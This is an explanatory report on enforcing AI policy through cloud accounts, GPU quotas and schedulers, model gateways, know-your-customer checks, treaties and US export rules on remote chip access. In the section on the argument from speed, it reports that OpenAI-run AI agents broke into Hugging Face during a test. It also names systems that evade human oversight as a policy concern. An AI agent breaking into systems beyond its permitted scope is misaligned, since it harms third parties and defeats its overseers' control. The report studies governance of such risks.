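# Enforcing AI policy in real time through cloud services, GPU schedulers and model gateways

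## How access to AI computing and AI models is granted

Advanced AI runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Most leading developers do not own the chips they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. They rent them from companies called compute providers, usually as a cloud service. Ordinary users usually just send questions over the internet to a model that someone else runs.

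Customers reach AI computing and AI models through cloud accounts, GPU schedulers (the software that assigns jobs to chips) and the interfaces in front of models. Together these systems make up the access layer, which grants or refuses access. Companies built it to get paid, share out scarce machines and keep fraudsters away. It could also apply rules about AI, such as who may rent chips, how many they may rent, and which requests a model may answer. Enforcing a rule in real time means applying it in this layer, while a refusal can still prevent the prohibited act.

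The chips are used mainly for training and inference. Training builds or changes a model by processing a large body of data and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how compute providers could help regulate AI, adds a design stage before training, when researchers try out architectures and datasets, and an enhancement stage after it, when they refine the trained model on a smaller dataset.

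### A rented training job

A small company renting chips for the first time to train a language model starts by opening a cloud account. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, it enters an email address and contact details, accepts the customer agreement, adds a payment method and types in a code sent by phone. Activation usually takes minutes but can take a day. The standard procedure has no step for explaining what the machines are for.

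AWS runs this stage and can refuse a customer by declining the account or closing it later. Cloud companies collect a name, a billing address, card details, IP addresses and the device in use, which is roughly what an online shop collects. Heim and colleagues point out that customers can fake much of this. A code sent to a phone shows only that someone has access to that phone. A know-your-customer (KYC) check is stricter, because the provider verifies who the customer is and who owns it, before or during service. Banks go further with high-risk clients and may commission an intelligence report on whoever ultimately controls the client. Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers could do the same for the few customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model, one of the most capable models.

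Even after opening an account, the company may be unable to rent any GPUs. Every AWS account has quotas that limit how much of each kind of machine it can run in each region. A launch request fails if it would exceed a quota, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas* (EC2 is AWS's machine-rental service). The European edition of AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a default quota of zero for the P family of GPU machines, which includes models with Nvidia's B200 chips.

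The company then asks AWS for a higher quota. AWS measures this quota in virtual CPUs, the ordinary processing capacity that comes with a machine, rather than in GPUs, so a customer who wants one large B200 machine has to request 192 of them. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* tells customers to file separately for each region, and the request includes a "use case description". This description is the closest a customer comes to stating a purpose in the ordinary procedure, though the advice on what to write there concerns machine types and whether they will run in parallel. AWS reviews all requests for an increase, but it also raises quotas automatically, without a request, as an account's usage grows.

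Google divides its quotas more finely. Customers request a quota for each GPU model in each region, plus a global quota for GPUs of all kinds, according to Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas*. Google offers no standard quota for machines with Nvidia's H200, B200, GB200 or GB300 chips, only quotas for committed-use contracts and for preemptible capacity, which Google can take back. One reason Google gives for having quotas is to protect other users from unforeseen spikes in usage, which has little to do with AI policy. A quota allows a customer to use chips but doesn't guarantee that any will be available.

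Google Cloud's *Use Dynamic Workload Scheduler* describes a scheduler that can queue a company's request for scarce GPUs instead of rejecting it. Google Cloud's *Schedule training jobs based on resource availability* lists the default wait for a training job as one day. Google operates this scheduler and could therefore delay or refuse a job there.

Customers often run another scheduler on the machines they rent. Slurm is a common choice. According to SchedMD, the company behind it, Slurm's central manager allocates machines to users for a set time, starts and monitors their jobs, and keeps the queue of pending work. An administrator can cap the size and duration of jobs and restrict who submits them. But if the customer administers the cluster, the customer's own administrator can lift the cap.

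Once the job starts, the company's code runs on the provider's hardware. The provider can read the power draw and the traffic between machines, which it already collects for maintenance. Some providers also record how hard each chip's cores and memory are working. These readings are called telemetry. Heim and colleagues found from interviews and published policies that, by design, providers typically cannot inspect or retain the code, the training data or the settings of the run.

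A cloud provider's power to intervene in a job is much greater than its ability to see what the job is doing. It can shut the job down, take away some of the machines or revoke the customer's account, but these measures are imprecise. In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could not selectively refuse to run a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

Last comes the bill. AWS charges for each second that a machine runs, with a one-minute minimum. The invoice is also a record that customers can hardly falsify, and it allows a rough calculation. The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. Say the company rented 1,000 chips for thirty days, and each chip can perform at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the most the company can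 have used is

1,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 2.6 million ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Chips are idle for part of the time while they wait for data, and at 40 per cent of peak speed the real total would be nearer 10<sup>24</sup>. The provider therefore has an upper bound on the size of any single training run, but cannot tell from the invoice alone whether the customer did one large run or fifty small ones, or spent the month answering users' questions with a finished model.

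### A request to a model

Querying a finished model takes seconds and follows a different process. Suppose a travel agency's software uses a commercial language model to draft replies to customers. The agency has registered with the model's provider, which receives requests from customers' software through an application programming interface (API). The provider has given the agency an API key, a secret string that identifies its account. Each time the agency needs a draft, its software sends the key along with a prompt, the text the model should respond to.

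The request arrives at a deployment gateway, which is software in front of the model that checks each request and response and can allow, change, limit or refuse it. *What is an AI gateway?*, an IBM explainer by Chrystal R. China, describes the usual functions. The gateway checks the key, counts the request against a rate limit, can filter the content or strip out personal data, and passes the request to a suitable copy of the model. The model then performs inference, producing its answer as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The answer returns through the gateway, which can inspect it too. A log may keep the prompt, output, time taken and number of tokens.

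IBM mostly describes gateways that a business installs between its own applications and the models they use. If the travel agency sets one up, it applies only to the agency's staff. The company that offers the model can run similar checks on all its customers' traffic.

A gateway operator has access to the text of prompts and responses, which telemetry lacks. The operator can refuse one prompt and answer the next, or block a customer's key to cut off access entirely. It knows much less about what happens after a response is delivered. If a customer such as a travel agency passes a draft on to somebody else, that exchange does not go through the gateway.

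### Renting chips, hosting models and serving one's own

A cloud provider that rents out bare chips manages accounts, machines and billing. If a customer loads a model onto those machines and opens it to the public, users' prompts go to the customer's software, and the provider can tell only that the hardware is in use. The provider can cut off the customer, but it has no gateway where it could block an individual user of the customer's model.

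A cloud provider that hosts models runs both the gateway and the chips. Epoch AI reports that the large clouds all do this, both for open-weight models and for models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A host can refuse a request, refuse a user or remove a model from its catalogue.

A developer that serves its own model has a further means of control because it can use training to shape what the model will answer before any filter applies. However, such developers often rent their computing hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. When someone queries OpenAI's model, OpenAI may handle the request while another company supplies the chips and electricity.

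Some companies fill all of these roles. Google rents out chips, hosts other developers' models and builds its own Gemini models at Google DeepMind on its own chips. Meta's AI lab also works mainly on its parent company's hardware. In these cases no outside provider controls the developer's access to chips, so any check on access is one the company runs on itself. Heim and colleagues want the rules for compute providers to cover such internal use, so that a company cannot avoid them by not classing itself as a customer.

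Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on any hardware that is large enough. If a cloud provider hosts the model as a service, requests to it pass through a gateway, as they do for other hosted models. If a customer runs the model on rented bare chips, the provider can only control the customer's account, limit their quota and shut off the chips. Someone who runs the model on their own machines needs no provider's permission.

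### What "real time" means

Real-time enforcement here depends more on whether a check comes before use than on how fast it is. A quota review that takes days still counts if the customer cannot start until it ends. Access can be refused at three points.

Before a job starts, the provider can withhold the account, the quota or the place in the queue, and a person has time to review documents. Heim and colleagues give the example of a rule under which a developer cannot access the chips for a very large training run until it proves that it has notified the government. But at this stage the provider can rely only on what the customer says the job will be.

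While a job runs, the provider can compare its telemetry with what the customer declared, and can slow the job, shrink it or stop it. But the customer has already used some of the computing by then, and a mistaken shutdown interrupts work that may be very expensive. The provider might intervene because of its own telemetry or a tip from a law enforcement agency.

The gateway receives the actual text of each request, and each decision covers only that text. Decisions must be fast enough that the user barely notices a delay, and a busy service makes them constantly, so software makes nearly all of them using rules that people wrote beforehand.

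Fines, lawsuits and sanctions apply after the developer has trained the model or the user has received the answer. An authority then has to discover the violation, prove it and impose a penalty. The threat of a penalty may well deter people, but it doesn't physically prevent them from going ahead. Account details and usage records from the access layer can also help investigators work out who did what.

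### How few companies control access

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Epoch converts every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, based on how many low-precision operations it can perform per second. These shares include chips that the companies keep for their own use, and Meta has no cloud division.

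The closest current figures for rented AI computing come from the market analysts at Synergy Research Group, and cover all cloud infrastructure, not only AI chips. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had 26 per cent of the world market, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Together they held 61 per cent of a market worth $168 billion that quarter, down from 62 per cent a year earlier, and Google's share rose by as much as AWS's fell. Oracle and Alibaba followed with 4 per cent each. SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time, with 3 per cent, and now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI considers AWS, Microsoft and Google "almost certainly" the top AI clouds as well.

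There are also only a few very large tenants. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all of them held by other companies.

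## The case for enforcing rules where access is granted

With so few owners and so few very large tenants, a government that wanted to check every big training run would need to contact only a few companies. People who favour enforcement in the access layer start from that fact. They object that existing AI law relies on developers to report on themselves, although developers have growing reasons to slant their reports. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that neither the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, nor the US executive order on AI had worked out a practical way to check these reports, such as random inspections. A company that rents out chips has its own records of what it rented and can switch the chips off. Supporters therefore propose making it an intermediary between governments and AI developers, to support the rules on developers rather than replace them.

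Governments already use private companies to enforce rules. Airlines have to keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to board some people. Cloud companies are legally required to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

### Four jobs for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, the provider protects customers' models from theft. It guards the building, patches the machines and keeps one customer's work separate from another's. Security matters for enforcement because a stolen model can end up on hardware where the rules can't be enforced. Heim and colleagues thought that providers' usual precautions, combined with decent security by the customer, would stop opportunistic attackers but not well-funded and persistent ones.

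A record keeper notes who rented which machines and for how long. If an AI system later causes a serious accident, investigators can use those records to find the company that built it. This is the easiest role to fill because providers already keep most of the records for billing. Under the proposal, providers would mostly store the records and hand them over only when the law requires it.

Verification takes more effort, because the provider has to check what customers tell it. Suppose a customer declares that it will train several small models, which fall outside a reporting rule, but trains one large model instead. The provider compares the declaration with the pattern of use and reports the mismatch to a regulator. Heim and colleagues thought such checks were likely to be feasible for large workloads, but not for finer details such as which data went into a model.

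The provider enforces rules by refusing or withdrawing service. It might turn away a developer whose licence application the government has rejected, or shut down an AI system that is spreading from computer to computer. It could also slow a job until an approval arrives, as a bank holds a suspicious transfer.

Cutting off an account is technically easy, but when Heim and colleagues wrote, no US legal authority explicitly required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that someone might later misuse. Existing powers also didn't cover risks from models developed in the US. Heim and colleagues wanted new legislation to include a way for customers to appeal.

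The US tried part of the record-keeping role. The executive order of October 2023 required reports on very large training runs and very large clusters, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats the order as a sign that such reporting is workable. It also concedes that nobody had tested the reporting's accuracy against customers who were trying to hide something, which is a major limitation because the rule is aimed at those customers.

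### Why chips are easier to control than code

The roles are of little use unless developers need large numbers of chips and can't hide them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that both conditions hold. They compare processing power, or compute, with the other inputs to AI and find that it has four useful properties.

Compute is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else's access, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. Data and algorithms, by contrast, can be copied without removing the original, and no one can reliably recall the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Compute is also quantifiable, since anyone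 with access can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, few firms supply it. Sastry and colleagues cite market figures, now several years old, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of contract production of the most advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that TSMC depends on.

Sastry and colleagues rate each ingredient, and the finished model, on all four properties:

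| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Supplied by few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements, though the ranking is hard to dispute. The bottom row matters as much as the top one. A trained model is a file that needs far less hardware to run than to train, so officials will struggle to find every copy. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on how people use AI cannot by themselves deal with the worst risks, and that governments also need some control over development. They add that a model can do damage out of proportion to its task. For example, if a model designs a dangerous pathogen in one laboratory, the design can travel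 anywhere.

Quantifiability lets a regulator turn a legal threshold into a number of chips. The 2023 order set its threshold for reporting a training run at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of that size would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent of peak speed. Their figure looks high. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and at a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second the number of chips comes to

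10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.34 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7.8 million) ≈ 38,000.

Either number was enormous in 2024. By December 2025, OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and a run at the threshold would have occupied only 2 to 4 per cent of them for three months. Counting is still easy, but a fixed threshold soon stops distinguishing exceptional runs from ordinary ones.

The argument also has a gap for models trained with little compute. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A limit low enough to catch a dangerous specialised model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute that any given ability requires. The paper's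 answer is that the most capable models of the day will still come from a handful of developers with the most chips, for as long as extra compute keeps improving models. That is a good answer for risks that first appear at the frontier, but it doesn't address abilities that were at the frontier two years ago and now require much less compute.

### The argument from speed

So far the case shows that providers could enforce rules. A separate argument says that for some rules they should, because nobody else is quick enough:

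1. Some harms from AI are complete before a court or a treaty body can act.
2. A provider can refuse access within seconds.
3. So some rules belong at the point of access.

Recent events support the first premise. In July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. California sued OpenAI over this and other alleged attacks on 16 November, about four months later, and that filing only began the case. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite the suit as a test of whether AI companies' safeguards are adequate. They complain more broadly that courts settle questions about AI agents "slowly, retrospectively, and through analogue legal processes", if at all.

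*Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike of an AI-enabled intruder moving from one machine to another inside a network in 27 seconds. A person who has to read an alert, think about it and withdraw access will be too late to stop such a move. But this is the time for one step of a break-in at a company, and it is little evidence of how long it takes to misuse a commercial model or to complete the damage.

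It does not cover training. A 90-day run gives a regulator time to write letters and a judge time to grant an injunction, if they know about it. The problem is that they may not know, rather than that they act too slowly, and the record keeper and the verifier do more to fix that than a fast refusal does. The first premise therefore holds best for requests to finished models and for agents acting on their own. For training, it applies mainly to the moment at the end when someone can copy the model.

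Providers can refuse quickly, as the second premise says, since software can reject a cancelled API key almost at once. Knowing whom to refuse is harder. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose a gateway that would rule on each interaction in under a tenth of a second, but that is a design target for a system they have not built. The gateway would also have to judge whether a request is dangerous, which is a different task from looking up a key. A provider can act in seconds only if somebody has already written the rule and the provider can observe whatever the rule depends on.

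The Hugging Face break-in fits the first premise much better than the second. The agents belonged to OpenAI and were running in one of its own tests, so OpenAI had no outside customer to turn away. A company renting OpenAI the chips would have seen little except that the chips were busy. Monitoring inside OpenAI might have stopped the agents, but OpenAI would then have been enforcing the rules on itself.

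Even if both premises are true, they don't show that a cloud company should enforce the rules, because slow courts are only a reason for somebody to act beforehand. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) similarly argues that litigation cannot supply the preventive authority needed for severe or large-scale harm, but it proposes a specialised public agency that borrows from the US regulators of medicines and consumer finance.

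Supporters of access-layer enforcement can accept the agency. It would still need someone to carry out its refusals, and for rented chips that has to be the company that holds the chips. The most defensible version of the view seems to be that a public body decides who may have access and on what terms, and the provider applies the decision. Blycha and colleagues, who strongly support machine-speed enforcement, also reject a purely private version. They argue that an organisation that writes all the rules for an AI agent it deploys can limit what the agent reaches, but that this does not settle what authority the agent acts under.

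### Harms that can be undone and harms that cannot

The argument from speed is weak where a late remedy, though annoying, still serves the law's purpose. If a model's mistake leads a shop to overcharge its customers, the shop can refund them a year later. If a developer fails to file a report on a training run, a regulator can fine it and demand the report.

Other harms cannot be undone. Nobody can recall a model's parameters once strangers have downloaded them, or withdraw a pathogen's design once it has been published. If people die, any compensation goes to others instead of the victims.

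Irreversibility can't be the only test, however. A hospital can't undo a leak of patient records either, and most legal systems deal with such leaks through fines and damages rather than by supervising every computer. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield also consider the size of the harm. They would leave most problems with AI, especially misuse, to penalties after the fact, and keep prior controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards, such as catastrophes and threats to national security. Sastry and colleagues include the same restraint among the guardrails they want around any control of compute. The case its supporters make therefore covers only a small set of dangers, and using gateways to block rude jokes or copyright infringement would need a different argument.

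Within that small set, wrongly allowing a large training run is the more serious mistake because it might lead to harm that no appeal can fix. When a provider wrongly refuses a run, the developer loses time and money, but an appeal can put most of that right. This is a strong reason to check before training starts, when there are few decisions and each is worth some thought.

This reasoning is weaker once a model is in service. Heim and colleagues warn that an attack on a widely used model could take down dozens of critical services across a country. A provider that switched off the model by mistake could cause the same outages. A gateway also makes so many decisions that even a low error rate produces many wrong refusals, most of which users won't bother to appeal.

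Rules set in advance also have a weakness that better engineering won't remove. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated lists of risks cannot reliably predict harms that appear only when people start using a system, and calls for more attention to remedies after harm occurs. A gate can stop only what its designers thought of, so it is best suited to dangers that are both foreseeable and irreparable, such as theft of a frontier model or help with making biological weapons.

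### What a treaty needs at home

Supporters of access-layer enforcement see it as compatible with treaties. A treaty binds states, but states don't train most of the models, so a government that agrees to limit training still has to make the companies on its territory comply.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system to stop anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of compute. Experts would revise the limit as algorithms improve. National law would require the large cloud companies to verify any customer who wants compute above a threshold, ask what the project is and refuse those who fail the check. The companies would log usage under each customer's name and report anything suspicious, and regulators would audit the logs.

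They compare the arrangement to income tax. A tax code sets the rate, employers deduct the tax before they pay their workers, and auditors look for cheats later. Because employers deduct the tax, the state doesn't have to chase millions of people for it. The cloud company is in the employer's position and applies the rule when it grants access.

Al Ramiah and colleagues draw on several existing agreements. The closest to their export-control proposal is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on lists of sensitive goods and each controls exports under its own law. The chemical and nuclear treaties add international inspectors, who can find violations, as they did in Iran in the early 2000s, but rely on governments to act on them. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear treaty and kept its weapons programme.

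These precedents support the claim that a treaty needs a domestic instrument, but they give less support for making a cloud company that instrument, because under Wassenaar national export-control authorities do that job. Wassenaar is also a discouraging example of national discretion. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite scholars who found that it had no noticeable effect on arms sales, since the profits were too tempting.

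A cloud check would also miss developers that own their chips, including Google and Meta. For them, the Pause Button relies on "offline licensing", in which the chip itself counts its operations and stops when it has used up its allowance, until an authority issues a new licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version in firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, could be ready within a year, but a capable adversary might tamper with it. The tamper-proof version needs new or refitted hardware and several years of research. Without either version, a pause enforced through the cloud would bind developers that rent chips but not some of the biggest companies that rent them out.

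Countries would need a reason to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on taking part. Heim and colleagues tentatively suggest a similar "club", but admit that it works only while the US and its partners lead in chipmaking. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the mechanisms a pause would need, most of which no one has built, and don't claim that the political will exists.

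### The comparison with banks

Supporters often compare such enforcement to the rules against money laundering. International standards require banks to verify their customers, keep records and act against illicit payments. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, tries to keep national rules consistent. *Beyond Training* (2026) traces the idea of similar duties for cloud companies to Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's proposal for know-your-customer checks. It adds that these duties could in principle cover companies that run finished models as well as those that train them.

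In some ways compute should be easier to police than money. There are far fewer large compute providers than banks, and the customers of interest spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a single job. Money launderers split large deposits into small ones to stay below the reporting limit (known as structuring), but Heim and colleagues argue that an AI developer would find it difficult to split a training run in the same way. If the threshold sits just above today's largest models and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, the developer would have to spread one run over more than ten providers, each with a big enough cluster to spare. This argument depends on lawmakers raising the threshold as models grow, but not so far that it exempts the next generation. It also depends on split runs staying impractical, but Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work by Google DeepMind that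 cut the bandwidth needed between groups of chips about a hundredfold.

Banks have a large advantage over compute providers because they handle the regulated thing itself. A bank knows the amount of a transfer and the accounts it moves between. A compute provider knows how many chips a customer has and how heavily they are used, but has to guess what they are used for.

The comparison with banking shows that a government can require an industry to check its customers, though it leaves open whether the results justify the expense. Al Ramiah and colleagues refer to the "success" of customer checks in finance, but their main example is a failure. In 2024 the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for systemic failings in its checks. The fine shows that regulators can punish violations, but also that a large bank could seriously neglect its duties under a well-established regime with supervisors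 watching. Neither Heim and colleagues nor Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate how much money laundering the rules prevent or what they cost banks and honest customers.

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer, whatever the customer wanted to run. Heim and colleagues report that critics thought such a broad requirement would do little against cyberattacks, while intruding on privacy and driving business to foreign competitors. Heim and colleagues prefer to check only the largest customers, which should reduce the intrusion and the lost business.

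The TD Bank case is also relevant to how cloud providers are themselves overseen. Some have invested heavily in the developers they would be checking, and Heim and colleagues think the two have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports. They suggest spot checks on providers, protection for whistleblowers and possibly a licensing scheme under which a provider could lose both its licence and its supply of advanced chips.

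## The case for law and treaties, and what the law now asks of data centres

Heim and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider could lose its licence, but this is possible only if a law requires it to hold one. The law-first view therefore makes statutes, regulators, courts and treaties the main way to control AI, and leaves cloud companies and gateway operators to carry out specific legal orders. A good deal of law applies before any harm is done, although critics tend to think of courts acting afterwards. Nobody may sell a new medicine or ship a missile part abroad until an authority has approved it, and export licences for AI chips work the same way.

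### Why a refusal needs a rule behind it

A system that can refuse requests quickly still needs a rule to apply, and until November 2026 the law often didn't provide one. A data centre in Malaysia could generally rent Nvidia chips to a Chinese company without breaking US export law, so better monitoring would not have stopped such rentals.

Reporting has the same problem, because US law generally prohibits companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). A provider that reported suspicious activity to the authorities would therefore take a legal risk. The verifier's role that Heim and colleagues propose may require a new statute before any new technology.

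Legitimacy is another reason to start with law. Deciding which foreign companies may rent large clusters means weighing national security against trade and relations with other states. A cloud company has no mandate to do that, and it earns money from the customers it would be judging. Voters can remove legislators but not the people who write a company's terms of service.

Due process matters most to customers whom a provider refuses by mistake. Suppose a provider drops a Singaporean start-up because it wrongly suspects a Chinese owner. Under a private contract, the start-up gets only the explanation and appeal the contract allows, which may be none. A public authority would normally have to publish its rule in advance, give reasons and accept review by another body.

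Law also covers companies that cloud checks miss because they own their chips. A court can fine Google or order it to stop an activity, just as it can with a company that rents chips. The authorities still have to find out about the activity, which is harder if the facility is hidden, but a cloud check wouldn't find a hidden facility either.

Perhaps the best argument for treaties is that some developers are beyond the reach of any American company. If a Chinese laboratory trains a model in China on Chinese chips, no American cloud company can stop it by refusing service. The Chinese government can stop it, but would presumably want something in return, such as the same limit on American laboratories. Unilateral controls may make that bargain harder to reach. *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned of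 countermeasures the day after the US announced its latest rule. No such bargain exists yet. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, sets general duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit training or chips.

People who favour enforcement in the access layer can accept nearly all of this, since most of them also want a public body to write the rules. They disagree with the law-first view about how much judgement the provider should exercise. A provider needs almost no judgement to refuse companies on a published list, but must rely almost entirely on its own judgement to refuse customers who seem to be training something dangerous. The more a rule depends on the provider's judgement, the less the legislature's legitimacy helps, because an employee of the provider is making the real decision.

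The Megaspeed investigation shows how long the law-first approach takes. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, and US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company's sites. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

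Nvidia's private refusal came long before any public penalty, which supports the argument from speed. But Nvidia acted only after officials had asked for its records, so the law may well have prompted the refusal. President Trump also suggested a diplomatic reason for the delay, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. A supporter of the law-first view could call that accountable judgement, since elected officials are supposed to weigh diplomatic consequences. But a rule that depends on diplomacy can also arrive late for reasons unrelated to AI.

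### How rented computing escaped export control

US export law developed around objects that cross borders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains the reasoning in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Sending a machine or its code abroad, or offering software for download, counted as an export. Letting a foreigner use software on an American server did not, as long as the foreigner could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

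For AI chips, this had the odd result that a Chinese company needed a licence to receive an advanced chip in Beijing or anywhere else, but could use the same chip over the internet without one. Representative Bill Huizenga objected, "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

The US government first tried to remedy the problem with identity checks instead of export licences. An executive order of January 2021 required the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Executive Order 14110, the October 2023 order on AI, added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department's January 2024 proposal combined the two requirements, and critics attacked it as too broad. In January 2025 the next administration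 revoked the 2023 order, which removed the legal basis for the reporting requirement but not for the identity checks, which still rested on the 2021 order.

The department had not finished the identity rule two years later. In January 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer drafted a bill that would have ordered the department to require the same checks within 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would have made little sense if a final rule had existed. The export rule of November 2026 amends other regulations and does not finalize the proposed identity rule.

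A second attempt used export controls. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and imposed controls on the parameters of the most capable closed models. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 BIS announced it would not enforce the framework, and it never did. During the House debate in January 2026, Representative Gabe Amo complained that the government had not replaced the framework and that no clear safeguards against remote access remained.

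### Two bills and a licence condition

That debate concerned the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The bill applies when a foreign person uses a network to access an item under US jurisdiction from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill also covers negligent access, though it leaves the standard for criminal guilt unchanged. Its supporters' examples included training models for weapons of mass destruction and systems that evade human oversight.

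The bill would let the department write rules but would not itself block anyone. For each rule, the department would have to tell two congressional committees what risk the rule addresses, how it would reduce that risk and how it might affect the economy. The committees could not veto the rule. The law-first view recommends roughly this division of labour, in which a legislature grants the power and supervises an agency that fills in the details.

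The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) reports that two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsor a companion bill, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS acted in November. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that BIS otherwise has no authority to require a licence for cloud access. The law firm Latham & Watkins is more cautious, referring to what many "perceive to be a gap".

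Three days after the House vote, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for licensing some advanced chips for sale to China. The final recipient must run "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the United States, and total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount of the same product sold for use in the US.

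The KYC condition is the closest that rule comes to real-time enforcement, and also the rule's weakest part. American officials can withhold a shipment if a test fails, but once the chips are in China, a Chinese company has to turn away customers on behalf of the US government, perhaps against the Chinese government's wishes.

The Cloud Security Act (H.R. 9546) addresses American cloud companies. U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) dates its introduction to 30 June 2026, four days later than Gottheimer's office does, and neither record shows any progress since. The sponsors also describe the bill inconsistently. Gottheimer's office says the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, but in the same announcement his co-sponsor, John Moolenaar, expects it to "require" them to verify their users' identities.

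The January draft would have required cloud companies to verify foreign customers and notify the intelligence agencies about those linked to specified foreign entities. It would also have required the Commerce Secretary to cut off any such customer found to be engaged in malicious cyber activity. A voluntary version would remove the legal risk of reporting but would leave each company free to ignore suspicious customers.

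### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

Without waiting for the Senate, BIS announced an interim final rule on 16 November and published it three days later. This kind of rule takes effect first, and the agency invites comments afterwards. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because an executive order requires the change.

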